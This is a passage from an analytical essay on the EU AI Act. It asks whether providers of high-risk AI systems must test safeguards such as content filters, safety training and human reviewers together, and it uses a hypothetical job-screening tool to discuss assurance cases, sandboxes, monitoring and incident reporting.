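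Neither kind of calculation can settle everything, because discrimination and loss of privacy have no common unit, so a provider has to give reasons as well as figures. Systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable on any of these readings. If the filter caused recruiters to reject mothers disproportionately, the company could not defend this by citing the hours the software saves.

Both the ALARP test and the economic test require the provider to know what the next measure would add, which depends on the measures already in place. A filter that catches only the cases a recruiter would have caught anyway does not reduce the risk, however well it performs alone. A fairly direct inference is that a provider needs to know about combined effects to apply either test correctly.

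### The duty to test the system

Article 9(6) to (8) makes it harder for a provider to judge residual risk by informed guesswork. The provider must test the high-risk AI system, as appropriate during development and in any event before placing it on the market or putting it into service. The tests must identify the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures, and ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the requirements of the section. Those requirements include Article 9(5), so testing should help to ensure that the overall residual risk is acceptable. Separate tests of the parts cannot do this if the parts affect one another.

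During the negotiations, the Council's text of November 2022 dropped the link between testing and the choice of measures. It would have required tests only to ensure that the system performed as intended and complied with the requirements. Parliament kept the link, added the word "targeted", and wanted providers to use the tests to weigh the measures against the system's benefits. The final law keeps the link but omits the weighing requirement.

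To find the most appropriate measures, a provider has to compare alternatives. In the job-screening example, recruiters leave 40 unfair rejections out of 100 without the filter and 35 with it. The filter prevents 50 unfair rejections on its own, but only 5 when recruiters also review the applications. A company that knew this might well switch to the version with the neutral note or to a different measure, which it would have little reason to do if it knew only the figure of 50.

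Article 9(8) requires the provider to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on a rate or probability, such as no more than 25 unfair rejections out of 100. The 2021 proposal said "preliminarily defined", which could have meant provisional, and Parliament proposed the clearer wording. The company therefore has to set its limit before the trial and cannot raise it to 40 after seeing a result of 35. The metric must also suit the job-screening software's purpose, which is to help recruiters choose applicants fairly, so a threshold for the number of summaries that still mention pregnancy would be a poor fit on its own.

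The negotiators also removed a sentence that a provider could have cited to avoid an expensive joint trial with recruiters. Under that sentence in the 2021 proposal, tests did not need to go beyond what was necessary to achieve the system's intended purpose. Estonia wanted it deleted because it had no legal content and could cause confusion, and the French presidency called it legally unnecessary. Since they regarded it as redundant, its removal does not show that they wanted more testing.

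### Where the text still allows separate tests

The most obvious objection to this view is that Article 9(4) refers to the combined application of requirements, which are legal duties rather than techniques. The usual reply is that requirements can interact only through the measures that implement them. A duty to be robust, for example, has no effect on an applicant until the provider implements it with something like a filter. The clause also ends by mentioning those measures.

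This reply works well for the maternity-leave problem because two requirements are involved. The company uses the filter to meet its risk management duty and the recruiter to meet its human oversight duty. The reply works less well for the filter and the safety training if the company presents both as risk management measures under Article 9. A strict reader could then say that only one requirement is involved, so the clause does not apply.

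A provider could also accept that the clause covers measures and still not run a test. The legislators wrote that systems "shall be tested" elsewhere in Article 9, but chose "due consideration" in paragraph 4. Portugal pointed out in 2021 that the proposal did not specify which kind of testing it meant, and suggested a new article to regulate testing. The possibilities it listed included unit tests, which check one component on its own, and integration tests, which check whether several components work together. The final law does not choose between the two, although at least one government had raised the distinction. This is probably the best evidence in the drafting history against a general duty to test combinations.

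Supporters of the broad reading can answer that paragraph 4 does not need to require a test because paragraphs 6 to 8 already require testing of the system as a whole. This is a strong answer for the filter and the safety training. Both operate inside the AI system, so the company would have to switch one off to avoid testing them together. A single test of the complete software measures their joint effect, though not how much each contributes.

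The argument is weaker for the recruiter, who is not a component of the system. A company could test the complete software, confirm that the override button works, and argue that it has tested the system. Under Article 9(7), testing "may include" real-world conditions, so a trial in an employer's own recruitment process is optional. However, the software is intended to support a recruiter's decision, and the company has to show that people can oversee it effectively. This would be hard to show without ever watching a recruiter use the software, but the text does not rule out relying on an expert's review of the interface.

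The interaction clause applies most clearly to the combination of the filter and the recruiter, which serve different requirements, while the testing duty applies most clearly to the filter and the safety training, which are part of the same software. The duty to reach an acceptable overall residual risk applies to both combinations, but it has no prescribed method.

Article 9(3) narrows this somewhat. Providers have to manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The company can change what its filter deletes, so it has to manage that interaction. If recruiters stop reading carefully because their employer gives them 200 applications an hour, the company can warn the employer and perhaps redesign the screen, but it cannot hire more recruiters. It could therefore argue that part of the resulting risk lies outside Article 9.

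A provider that tests its measures separately and multiplies the results is assuming that they work independently. Article 9 does not forbid this assumption, but it requires the residual risk to be acceptable, and the multiplied figure may be wrong, so the provider needs some basis for the assumption. If a market surveillance authority asked the job-screening company for that basis, an earlier trial of a similar filter with similar recruiters might be enough. Separate test reports on the filter and the recruiters, even good ones, would not show whether the two work independently.

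## The view that requirements are checked one by one, mostly on paper

Critics of the Act's approach give reasons to doubt that anyone will ask the job-screening company, before its software goes on sale, how the filter and the recruiters work together. The company assesses itself, mainly from documents its own staff wrote, and will probably go through them article by article. It could find adequate evidence for every article and still not know how many applicants the model, the filter and the recruiters together reject unfairly. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) paraphrases Article 9(4) as a rule about combining measures, but the article does not prescribe a test, so the company might respond with only a paragraph in the risk management file.

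Critics have mostly made only parts of this argument. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) come closest to making all of it. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, they write that the interaction between the accuracy requirement and the others matters for compliance in practice, but they leave it out of their analysis. Others object to self-assessment, to paper evidence or to treating fundamental rights as a matter of product safety. Their criticism does not address how safety measures affect one another, so the claim that conformity assessment overlooks these effects is an inference from it.

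### Providers that assess themselves

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) predicts that the vast majority of Annex III systems will go through internal control. In a small company, the people who decide whether a joint trial is worthwhile may also have to pay for it and postpone the launch if the result is bad.

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, examines how organisations currently assess such systems and draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five member states. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical faults, and legal or business risks, although some also looked for bias. Nobody interviewed about employment mentioned the right to engage in work. Interviewees who discussed the same system sometimes disagreed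 about whether it was high-risk.

The interviewees also had different ideas of what counts as a safety measure. Some named data protection rules, and others named bias tests, external audits or human oversight. Human oversight was especially popular. FRA found few examples of measures that demonstrably work, and said in its press release that the effectiveness of current approaches is unproven (FRA, 2025). The agency concluded that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise.

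The interviews took place from summer 2024 to early 2025, when many organisations were still waiting for guidance, so they do not show how companies will behave once the requirements apply. The agency's criticism concerns single measures and single rights, but it is also relevant to combinations, because a company that cannot tell whether its filter works is unlikely to know how the filter changes its recruiters' work.

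### What documents can miss

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried a self-assessment on an art installation that reads visitors' facial expressions through a webcam and changes the course of a film in response. They rebuilt the installation's emotion recognition model and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The exercise followed steps similar to those of a conformity assessment, but it was not one in the legal sense.

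According to its documentation, the model chose the right emotion out of four about 54% of the time. Testing showed that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% each emotion would get if confidence were spread evenly. The accuracy figures in the documentation did not show this. Autischer and colleagues then built a larger model with better data, which reached 68% accuracy and 79% confidence.

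This small model had a problem in a single component. A problem caused by an interaction would be harder to find, because even a thorough test of the model alone would miss it. The trial also shows how much a self-assessor decides. The catalogue covers six dimensions, but the researchers had time to assess only reliability and fairness. They left out "autonomy and control", the dimension closest to human oversight. The improved model was right only 46% of the time for people over 70. The researchers recorded this as a known limitation and did not fix it, because they found no further data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that other uses would require a solution before certification.

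### Sixty-six checks for eleven requirements

Assessors have to turn the EU AI Act's general wording into things to check before they can assess a system against it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) does this in more detail than most.

They first grouped the Act's duties under 11 headings. Seven, including human oversight, transparency and fairness, came from the ethics guidelines of an expert group that advised the Commission. The other four were quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The researchers split these headings into 48 smaller requirements and assigned 66 verification activities to them. They took the activities from international standards, an auditing manual and data protection law, and used research papers where those sources were too vague. They also labelled each activity by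 whether it examines data, the model, processes or the final product.

Each activity is also labelled as either a test, which measures how a system behaves, or a control, which checks that a procedure, document or safeguard is in place. Of the 66 activities, 13 are tests and 53 are controls, including all seven for human oversight. An assessor confirms, for instance, that an operator can take over at any time and that logs record what happened. For the job-screening software, these checks would show that recruiters can change the ranking, but not how many unfair scores they correct.

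The tests can also leave out the final result. The activity of verifying that the provider has applied fairness metrics across protected groups is labelled data, model and processes, but not final product. The job-screening company could carry it out on the model's scores alone, and the result would then not cover what the filter or the recruiters do afterwards.

Each activity belongs to one heading, although a few concern more than one requirement. "Human fallback", under robustness, means handing control to a person when the system fails, so it also concerns oversight. Two activities under technical documentation gather evidence for many requirements at once, but only by collecting and cross-referencing results. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find weaknesses, is the closest to a joint test. If testers attack the finished software with its filter switched on, the result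 reflects both the filter and the model's safety training. However, the listed activity is to examine whether such testing takes place.

The researchers applied the list to a system that Scania, a Swedish vehicle maker, is testing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks. When a detection is uncertain, the system alerts a person, who has to verify it, so two measures act together. The case study lists this arrangement under fallback. Its entry for performance evidence includes the detection rate, speed under heavy traffic and robustness to noise, but not the share of attacks that get past both the software and the person.

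Buscemi and colleagues do not consider their list complete. They write that conformity comes from structured combinations of controls and tests instead of isolated checks, by which they mean combinations of different kinds of evidence. An assessor could have both kinds for the filter and both kinds for the recruiters without knowing what effect the two have together.

### Eighty-seven duties and forty sources of risk

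In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich looked for the risks behind the legal text. They first used an international standard for writing technical requirements to divide Articles 8 to 15 into single duties, splitting any passage that contained several verbs such as "shall". Article 9(6), for example, became two duties because it requires providers to test the system and also specifies what the tests must ensure.

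This produced 111 statements. The team removed those that only grant permission, address the Commission or introduce a list, which left 87 duties. They also removed Article 8, reasoning that it only requires providers to meet the articles that follow. But Article 8 also requires providers to take the risk management system into account, so the team dropped a sentence that links the requirements to one another.

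Four engineers and researchers then sorted the duties into three groups: 27 directly address a risk specific to AI, 40 require an organisational process and 20 require documents. All 18 duties in Article 9 fell into the process group, and by the team's rules the clause on interaction should be one of them. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the classification describes the type of duty and does not mean that Article 9 is unrelated to risk. But a company that treats the clause as a process duty may be satisfied once it has a procedure for considering interactions.

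The team compiled a list of 40 sources of risk from the raters' notes, such as unrepresentative data, automation bias and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). The list does not include one safety measure weakening another. However, one entry, output that people cannot interpret, draws on two articles because it concerns both transparency and human oversight. The maternity-leave case fits this entry because the recruiter sees a low score without the reason for it. An assessor with the list would have reason to check whether recruiters understand the scores, and might then discover that the filter is causing the low score.

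The team warns against using the list as a checklist. It contains only the risks that the articles name or imply, while Article 9 requires providers to identify all known and foreseeable risks. The raters all worked at the same institution and had similar training, and they agreed least often about which duties address an AI risk. Lawyers might have sorted some of those duties differently.

### Requirements written from a system's documentation

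A developer with a general list must still work out what each item means for a particular product. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) evaluates TERE4AI, an open-source tool that automates this step. A script divides the amended Act into articles, paragraphs and points. A language model extracts duties, permissions and exemptions from 30 articles and annexes, and a second model accepts or rejects each one. When a developer submits a system, the tool reads the system's documentation, proposes facts about the system and uses them to determine its risk level. The language model then writes requirements for that system, one article at a time.

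The researchers ran the tool on two open-source programs, one that ranks CVs for hiring and one that analyses medical scans. Its input was three documents for the hiring program and two for the medical one, and no code. It produced 126 requirements for the hiring program and 124 for the medical one. Five experts in AI ethics rated a random sample of 37, all from Articles 9 to 15. A majority rated all 37 highly for correctness and completeness and 35 highly for clarity, and considered 36 specific to the system.

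These marks are weaker evidence of completeness than they seem, because the experts compared each requirement with the passages it cited, so a duty that the tool had missed could not lower the score. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the hiring program named code files that none of the experts opened. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues state that the tool does not certify a system or replace a lawyer.

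Because the tool handles each article separately, a requirement can combine several duties from one article but not duties from two. The tool labels most requirements with the ethical principles they support, and the 37 requirements in the sample carry 84 labels in total. These labels can show that a requirement concerns both oversight and robustness, but they do not require anyone to measure the two together.

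In their comments, the experts favoured even smaller units. The two requirements that fell short on clarity were about 300 and 350 words long, and one expert suggested splitting such items into verifiable parts. This would help developers know when a task is finished, but it would leave the assessor with more separate results. A sixth expert, who rated only part of the sample, found the requirements difficult to assess in isolation and proposed that specialists in governance, law and engineering discuss them as a group.

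Researchers also judge compliance software by the articles it covers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) does so on the grounds that a tool that omits robustness or data governance could steer users away from necessary safeguards. A checker that dealt with each article separately would do well on this measure, even if it never asked users whether their safeguards interfere with each other.

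### The choices inside a single requirement

Even one requirement can be hard to reduce to a single result. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show how many decisions this leaves to the provider. Their example is software that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. If two people in a group of 1,000 have melanoma, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99.8% of the time but finds neither case.

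The provider therefore has to choose a suitable metric. Recall is the share of melanomas that the program finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary appointment, which favours recall, but a program that sends everyone to a dermatologist would have perfect recall and be useless. The provider can report both figures or combine them into one. A combined figure is easier to compare with a limit, but it hides how much weight the provider gave to each type of error.

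The result also depends on the test data. The data may include enough women and enough people with dark skin, but too few women with dark skin for the provider to notice that the program fails them. If there are several photographs of each patient, dividing them into training and test sets by patient rather than by photograph gives a better idea of how the program will perform on new people.

Finally, the provider must decide what level of accuracy is good enough, which depends partly on how many of the system's errors the people around it can be expected to catch. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, a program that replaces check-ups by a dermatologist would have to outperform dermatologists, while one that supports a family doctor might be acceptable with a lower score. It is difficult to set the threshold without considering both accuracy and human oversight, though the researchers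 do not present this as an interaction between the two.

The Act requires providers to document their metrics and explain why they are suitable, but it does not prescribe any. At the job-screening company, the filter team might report that the filter removes 98% of references to pregnancy, and another team might report that nine out of ten recruiters can find the button that changes a score. Both figures could be correct and well documented, but an assessor could not calculate the number of unfair rejections from them. The earlier estimate of 20 was possible only because both tests counted the same thing. If each team chooses a metric for its own article, an assessor may be unable to calculate the measures' combined effect, even assuming they are independent.

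### Fundamental rights and product safety

Some legal scholars trace the problem to the type of law the EU chose. The Act takes its method from rules for products such as toys and lifts, and uses it to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that the mixture may not work unless it accounts for the structural differences between product safety law and fundamental rights law. In another version of the article, they compare the Act to a medley that may deliver too little of either.

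*The EU AI Act*, a post on the IACL-AIDC constitutional law blog, contrasts product rules with rights. Product rules set out in advance what a manufacturer must do and have mostly dealt with things that are easy to measure, whereas courts work out the content of a right such as non-discrimination afterwards, as they hear arguments about individual cases and their circumstances. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes the related point that Article 9, under which a provider applies controls and then accepts the residual risk, uses the language of product safety rather than that of a bill of rights. Other scholars add that calculating probability and severity can overlook harm that accumulates from many practices that each do little damage.

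Kaminski (2026) examines the consequences of treating AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes. Recruitment is one such process. The CE marking covers only the recruitment software, but an applicant's chances also depend on how recruiters use it and how much time their employer gives them.

These writers do not address how a filter affects a reviewer, but their argument suggests why the issue could go unnoticed. If the woman in the maternity-leave example sued, a court would probably consider everything that led to her rejection, including the low score, the deleted sentence and the recruiter's failure to open her application. An assessor who treats the software as a product with a list of properties, however, could approve the filter and the override button separately. The Act narrows this difference somewhat, because the assessor must consider the intended purpose and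 Article 14 brings the recruiter into the assessment.

### Replies to the critics

Engineers normally begin an assessment by breaking general requirements into smaller ones. Verifying that a person can stop a system is easier than verifying that the system is safe, and authorities can compare two assessments only if the assessors checked similar things. Schnitzer and colleagues took their rules for splitting requirements from an established engineering standard. Buscemi and colleagues designed their list so that others could extend it. For example, a provider could add a trial of the filter with recruiters as a 67th activity.

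This is a good defence of the lists, but software engineers who test components separately usually go on to test them together. The published lists cover separate testing in detail but have no specific item for combined testing, so a provider who relies on them would have to add it on its own initiative or because it reads Article 9 as requiring it.

Reviewing documents and testing are less separate than some critics imply. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems, and the technical documentation must contain the test reports. An assessor who reads a report on a good test of the safeguards working together has strong evidence. Relying on documents becomes a problem when they describe only separate tests, or when an assessor accepts the existence of a safeguard as proof that it works.

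A further reply is that self-assessment has legal consequences. The company signs a declaration that its software conforms, and it remains responsible for the software's compliance. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, authorities can fine providers up to €15 million for breaching the high-risk requirements. *AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that, in liability claims, breaching them is strong evidence of a defect. A careful company might therefore run a joint trial of its safety measures just to protect itself.

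How much this deters a careless company depends on what the law requires. If the filter and the recruiters together leave an unacceptable risk, the declaration is false, whatever the separate reports show. If the risk is acceptable but the company never measured it, the declaration is false only if the Act requires a joint test, which is disputed. In either case, the company faces no penalty until somebody discovers the problem.

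Public authorities may do so after the software is on sale. FRA explains that under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a provider's documentation when they need it for their work. In certain situations, they can also ask a market surveillance authority to organise technical testing. If several mothers complained to an equality body about the same employer, it could request a test that starts from the rejections and works backwards. Such a test would have a good chance of exposing the filter's role. But the mothers would already have lost the jobs, and they would have had to suspect the software after receiving only a rejection.

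## The view that the safeguards should be judged together by their results

A third view is that assessors should judge the safeguards together by the outcome for applicants. An assessor would test the job-screening software with the safety training, the filter and the recruiters all in place, to find out how many applicants are still rejected unfairly. If that number is above a set limit, the system would fail the assessment, even if each safeguard did well when tested separately.

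This view has two forms, which differ mainly in when the evidence becomes available. In the first, the provider shows before sale that the whole set of safeguards works, using an assurance case, which is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about the system. The second is based on the assumption that combined effects show up mainly in use, so the evidence comes from trials with real customers, monitoring and incident reports. The Act provides for these three sources but does not mention assurance cases. Most research on assurance cases for AI concerns AI in general or the most advanced models, so applying it to conformity assessment requires some inference.

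### The parts of an assurance case

The best-known kind of assurance case is the safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, and carmakers, healthcare organisations and the high-rise building sector have since adopted it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Assurance cases can also concern security or reliability. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy in which concrete evidence supports the lower claims, which then serve as evidence for the claims above them.

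Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, distinguish three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts, for example through test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. With the figures from the earlier example, the job-screening company might write this case:

| Part | Content |
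|---|---|
| Main claim | Of every 100 unfair rejections that would occur without safeguards, at most 25 remain |
| Context | Employers follow the instructions, and recruiters have enough time to open the original applications |
| Supporting claims | The filter prevents 50 of the 100; recruiters catch 60% of the rest |
| Evidence | One test report on the filter and one on the recruiters |
| Argument | 40% of 50 is 20, which is below 25 |
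| Assumption | Recruiters catch errors just as well when they read filtered summaries |

The assumption is false because the filter deletes information that recruiters need. In an assurance case, the calculation depends on this assumption, so a careful author has to state it and find evidence for it. The obvious way to get that evidence is to test the filter and the recruiters together.

If that trial leaves 35 unfair rejections, the main claim is false and the company has to change something, such as by replacing the deleted sentences with neutral notes. It could then repeat the trial. If 22 unfair rejections remain, the joint result directly supports the main claim. The separate reports would still help explain that result, but the claim would no longer depend on multiplying their figures.

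### Assurance cases for AI

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies a similar method to a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer first confirms that, without safeguards, the assistant could give meaningful help to someone who wants to cause large-scale harm. It then describes in detail who that person is and how they could cause the harm, and converts a risk level that its safety policy states in words into a numerical threshold. The main claim is that, with safeguards, the expected harm (the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood) stays below this threshold. Because the threshold applies to the assistant with all its safeguards, the developer has to estimate their combined effect.

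Other assurance cases can have the same weakness as checking requirements one by one. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and classified the arguments in them. In a layered argument, the system is acceptable because every layer of protection meets its own criteria. Their example is a document evaluation system, similar to one for job screening. It has documented approval, scores above 95% in fairness and robustness tests, allows only approved users to change the model, and detects incidents within 24 hours. The example also assumes that someone has verified the interfaces between the layers. But the job-screening company could verify that its filter passes text to the recruiter's screen correctly and still not know how the missing text affects the recruiter's decisions.

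A barrier argument holds that several independent safeguards protect the system, so the others still work if one fails. The argument is only as strong as the evidence that the safeguards are independent. The filter and the recruiter are not, because the recruiter reads what the filter leaves. Lee and colleagues recognise the general problem. They write that nobody can assess an AI system's safety separately from the surrounding system and its users' workflows, and they count user studies of human oversight as evidence. A company that followed this advice would test the recruiters with the filter switched on.

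The method also works for harms other than physical injury. *E-LENS* (2025) adapts assurance cases to ethical requirements and treats the argument about an AI model as one part of a broader argument about the whole system. For job screening, that broader argument would have to cover both the filter and the recruiters. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) proposes using generative AI to produce formal arguments linked to evidence, and cites the Act's high-risk requirements as one reason such arguments are becoming more important.

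Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, according to Feakins and colleagues, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them the subject of a research programme in 2024. That work often focuses on catastrophic risks. An unfair rejection is much less severe than a catastrophe but far more common, so the job-screening company could test its main claim directly on a sample of applications, which a developer worried about a catastrophe cannot do.

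### Confirming evidence and chosen scenarios

A company arguing that its product is safe has a reason to look for supporting evidence. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. Feakins and colleagues discuss a critic of safety cases for advanced AI who thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Generative AI could make the problem worse, because a company could produce a polished argument in an afternoon without running any new tests.

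Feakins and colleagues reply that this criticism applies to safety cases that developers write only after the system is finished. A proper safety case grows out of risk management and continues from the first design until the system is retired. They compare this with aerospace, where engineering decisions made throughout development make a system safe to deploy, and test planes not crashing is only part of the argument. They also object to splitting the case for an advanced model into separate cases for stages such as pretraining, because the main strength of a safety case is that it evaluates the system as a whole.

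This explains well how to write a safety case, but it does not prevent a company from writing a bad one. An independent reviewer could ask for the missing trial, and *LLMs as Judges* explores whether language models could do part of the reviewing. Under internal control, however, the job-screening company does not need a reviewer. Recording doubts would help somewhat. If the company wrote that it had never tested recruiters on filtered summaries, a market surveillance authority would at least know what to investigate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that some uncertainty remains even in typical cases with much well-supported material, and examines how to judge confidence despite it.

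A results test also depends on the situations it includes. If no applicant in the trial has a gap in her employment, the maternity-leave problem will not appear and the software may pass. Lee and colleagues argue that confidence in any conclusion drawn from tests depends on how well the test conditions represent actual use, and that past results cannot guarantee future behaviour. The misuse case has the same weakness, because its estimate covers only the attacker that the developer chose to describe.

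Separate tests depend on chosen scenarios just as much, and they also require assuming that the safeguards do not affect each other. An assurance case also makes the choice of scenarios visible. An equality body that read "recruiters have enough time to open the original applications" could object that many recruiters do not. Trying the software in an actual recruitment process is probably the best way to widen the range of scenarios.

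### Trials with real users before sale

The Act allows such trials, and its definition of their purpose suits a joint test. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, providers test in real-world conditions, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and verify that the system conforms to the Act. The job-screening company could run a trial with several employers before selling its software.

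The company would first write a plan for the trial, covering the objectives, the method, and the places, people and period involved, and submit it to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The company also has to register the trial. The trial may last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length.

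The 2026 amendment opened this route to makers of regulated products such as toys and medical devices. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states permit trials of products in Section B of Annex I, such as machinery, to verify that they conform to Articles 8 to 15. A state must first adopt a framework with a mandatory test plan.

Participants must give informed consent, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* sets out, and they can ask for the system's outputs to be reversed or disregarded. This protects applicants, but it could also make the combination of filter and recruiter look somewhat better in a trial than it is. Recruiters who know they are being studied may read more carefully than usual, and applicants who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse.

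The company could also apply to a regulatory sandbox, where a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time with an authority's guidance. The amendment gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have at least one in operation, four months before the requirements apply to job screening. The AI Office may run another at Union level. The provider and the authority agree on a plan, which may include real-world testing. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and what the participants learned, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

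Providers may use the exit report in their conformity assessment. Under Article 57, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take it "positively into account" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 57*). The job-screening company has no notified body, so the report would mainly strengthen its documentation and help it answer an authority's questions later.

A sandbox's design affects how much it reveals about combined safeguards. EP Think Tank's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites research by Novelli and others that lists the level of realism among the choices for the testing phase. A sandbox that ran the software on past job applications would test the model and the filter together but leave out the recruiters.

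Companies may also choose not to join a sandbox. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that participation is voluntary, that the authority cannot relax the rules, and that completing a sandbox successfully does not give a presumption of conformity. A provider might therefore prefer to follow harmonised standards. Ahern also warns that national sandboxes could interpret the Act differently, so one authority might expect a joint trial and another might not. Little empirical research exists on whether sandboxes work, and most experience with them comes from financial technology.

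### Monitoring and incident reports

Once a system is on sale, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and to evaluate whether it still meets the requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider must write it before the assessment. Under a good plan for job screening, the provider would record each low score, whether the filter had deleted anything from the summary, and whether the recruiter changed the score. If recruiters corrected far fewer scores after a deletion, the provider would have found the interaction.

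The text does not clearly require this comparison. *Article 72*, in the Commission's online AI Act Service Desk edition, requires monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of the "interaction with other AI systems". That covers, for instance, a link to another company's interview software, but not the effect of a filter on a recruiter within one recruitment process. The duty to check continued compliance is broader, and if the overall residual risk must stay acceptable, the company needs to know the safeguards' combined result.

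Employers also hold much of the data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so the company would be wise to secure access in its contracts. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. The European Union removed the Commission's power to make such a template binding, and a recital of the 2026 amendment describes it as voluntary. Many companies may still copy the template, so including a field for the combined effect of safeguards could have more influence than its voluntary status suggests.

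Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious damage to health, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Discrimination against mothers in recruitment could be such a breach, and the word "indirectly" suggests that it would count even if a recruiter made the final decision. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

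The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 73*, until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is especially useful when the harm may come from several parts interacting. If the job-screening company replaced its filter on the first day, investigators might never learn whether the model, the filter or the recruiters had caused the rejections.

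The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns. One rejected mother looks like any other unsuccessful applicant, but similar reports from ten employers would suggest that the software is the cause. This only works if somebody reports the incidents, though, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the threshold for a serious incident as vague.

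Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is therefore doubtful whether any provider has to report before then.

The main objection to relying on monitoring is that it finds harm only after it has occurred, when the rejected mothers have lost the jobs. The best reply is that some interactions are too rare for a trial to find reliably. If an interaction affected one applicant in 1,000 on average, a trial with 500 applicants would have about a 60% chance of including no cases, while monitoring 200,000 applicants over a year would cover about 200. But the rarity of some interactions does not excuse a company from looking beforehand for one as common as the maternity-leave problem.

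### Changes that require a new assessment

A provider must carry out a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This rule matters for combined safeguards because changing one can alter the effect of another. Suppose the developer of the language model updates its safety training, and the model starts writing vaguer summaries. The filter stays the same, but recruiters may have even less information to help them question a low score. Lee and colleagues point out that the company that built its product on the model may not control such updates.

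*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) shows how hard it can be to decide whether a system has changed substantially. The paper describes software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and adds explanations of what would have changed a patient's score. Hospital engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is still the same system. But clinicians find the explanations have become useless in discussions with patients' families, and many want a full reassessment.

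Ferrario proposes comparing more than accuracy. A system remains the same if it keeps its function, its commitments on matters such as fairness and explanation, and the degree to which it fulfils them. The hospital probably has a new system by this test, unless the provider planned the changes in advance. The test would help identify updates that affect several safeguards at once while accuracy stays the same. However, Ferrario sums up the degree of fulfilment in a single level, so a gain in fairness could hide a loss in usable explanations. Ferrario presents the idea as a way of thinking about audits, not as a validated procedure.

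Ferrario also asks when two copies of a system in use at the same time count as the same system. Ferrario argues that the Act has no criterion of its own for this, which leaves it unclear how far evidence from one installation applies to another. The job-screening company might run its trial at an employer whose recruiters read 20 applications an hour, then sell identical software to one whose recruiters read 200. The filter and the recruiters together might produce different results at the second employer.

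### The closest thing to a results test in the Act

The ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent treats safeguards as a group. It has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider violates the ban by supplying a system intended to produce such material, or by supplying a system that lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" when the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that users can obtain without significant technical changes. These safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

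Recital 12 lists possible safeguards together, including refusal training, filtering, cleaning the training data, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on notices from the public. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material in each specific case.

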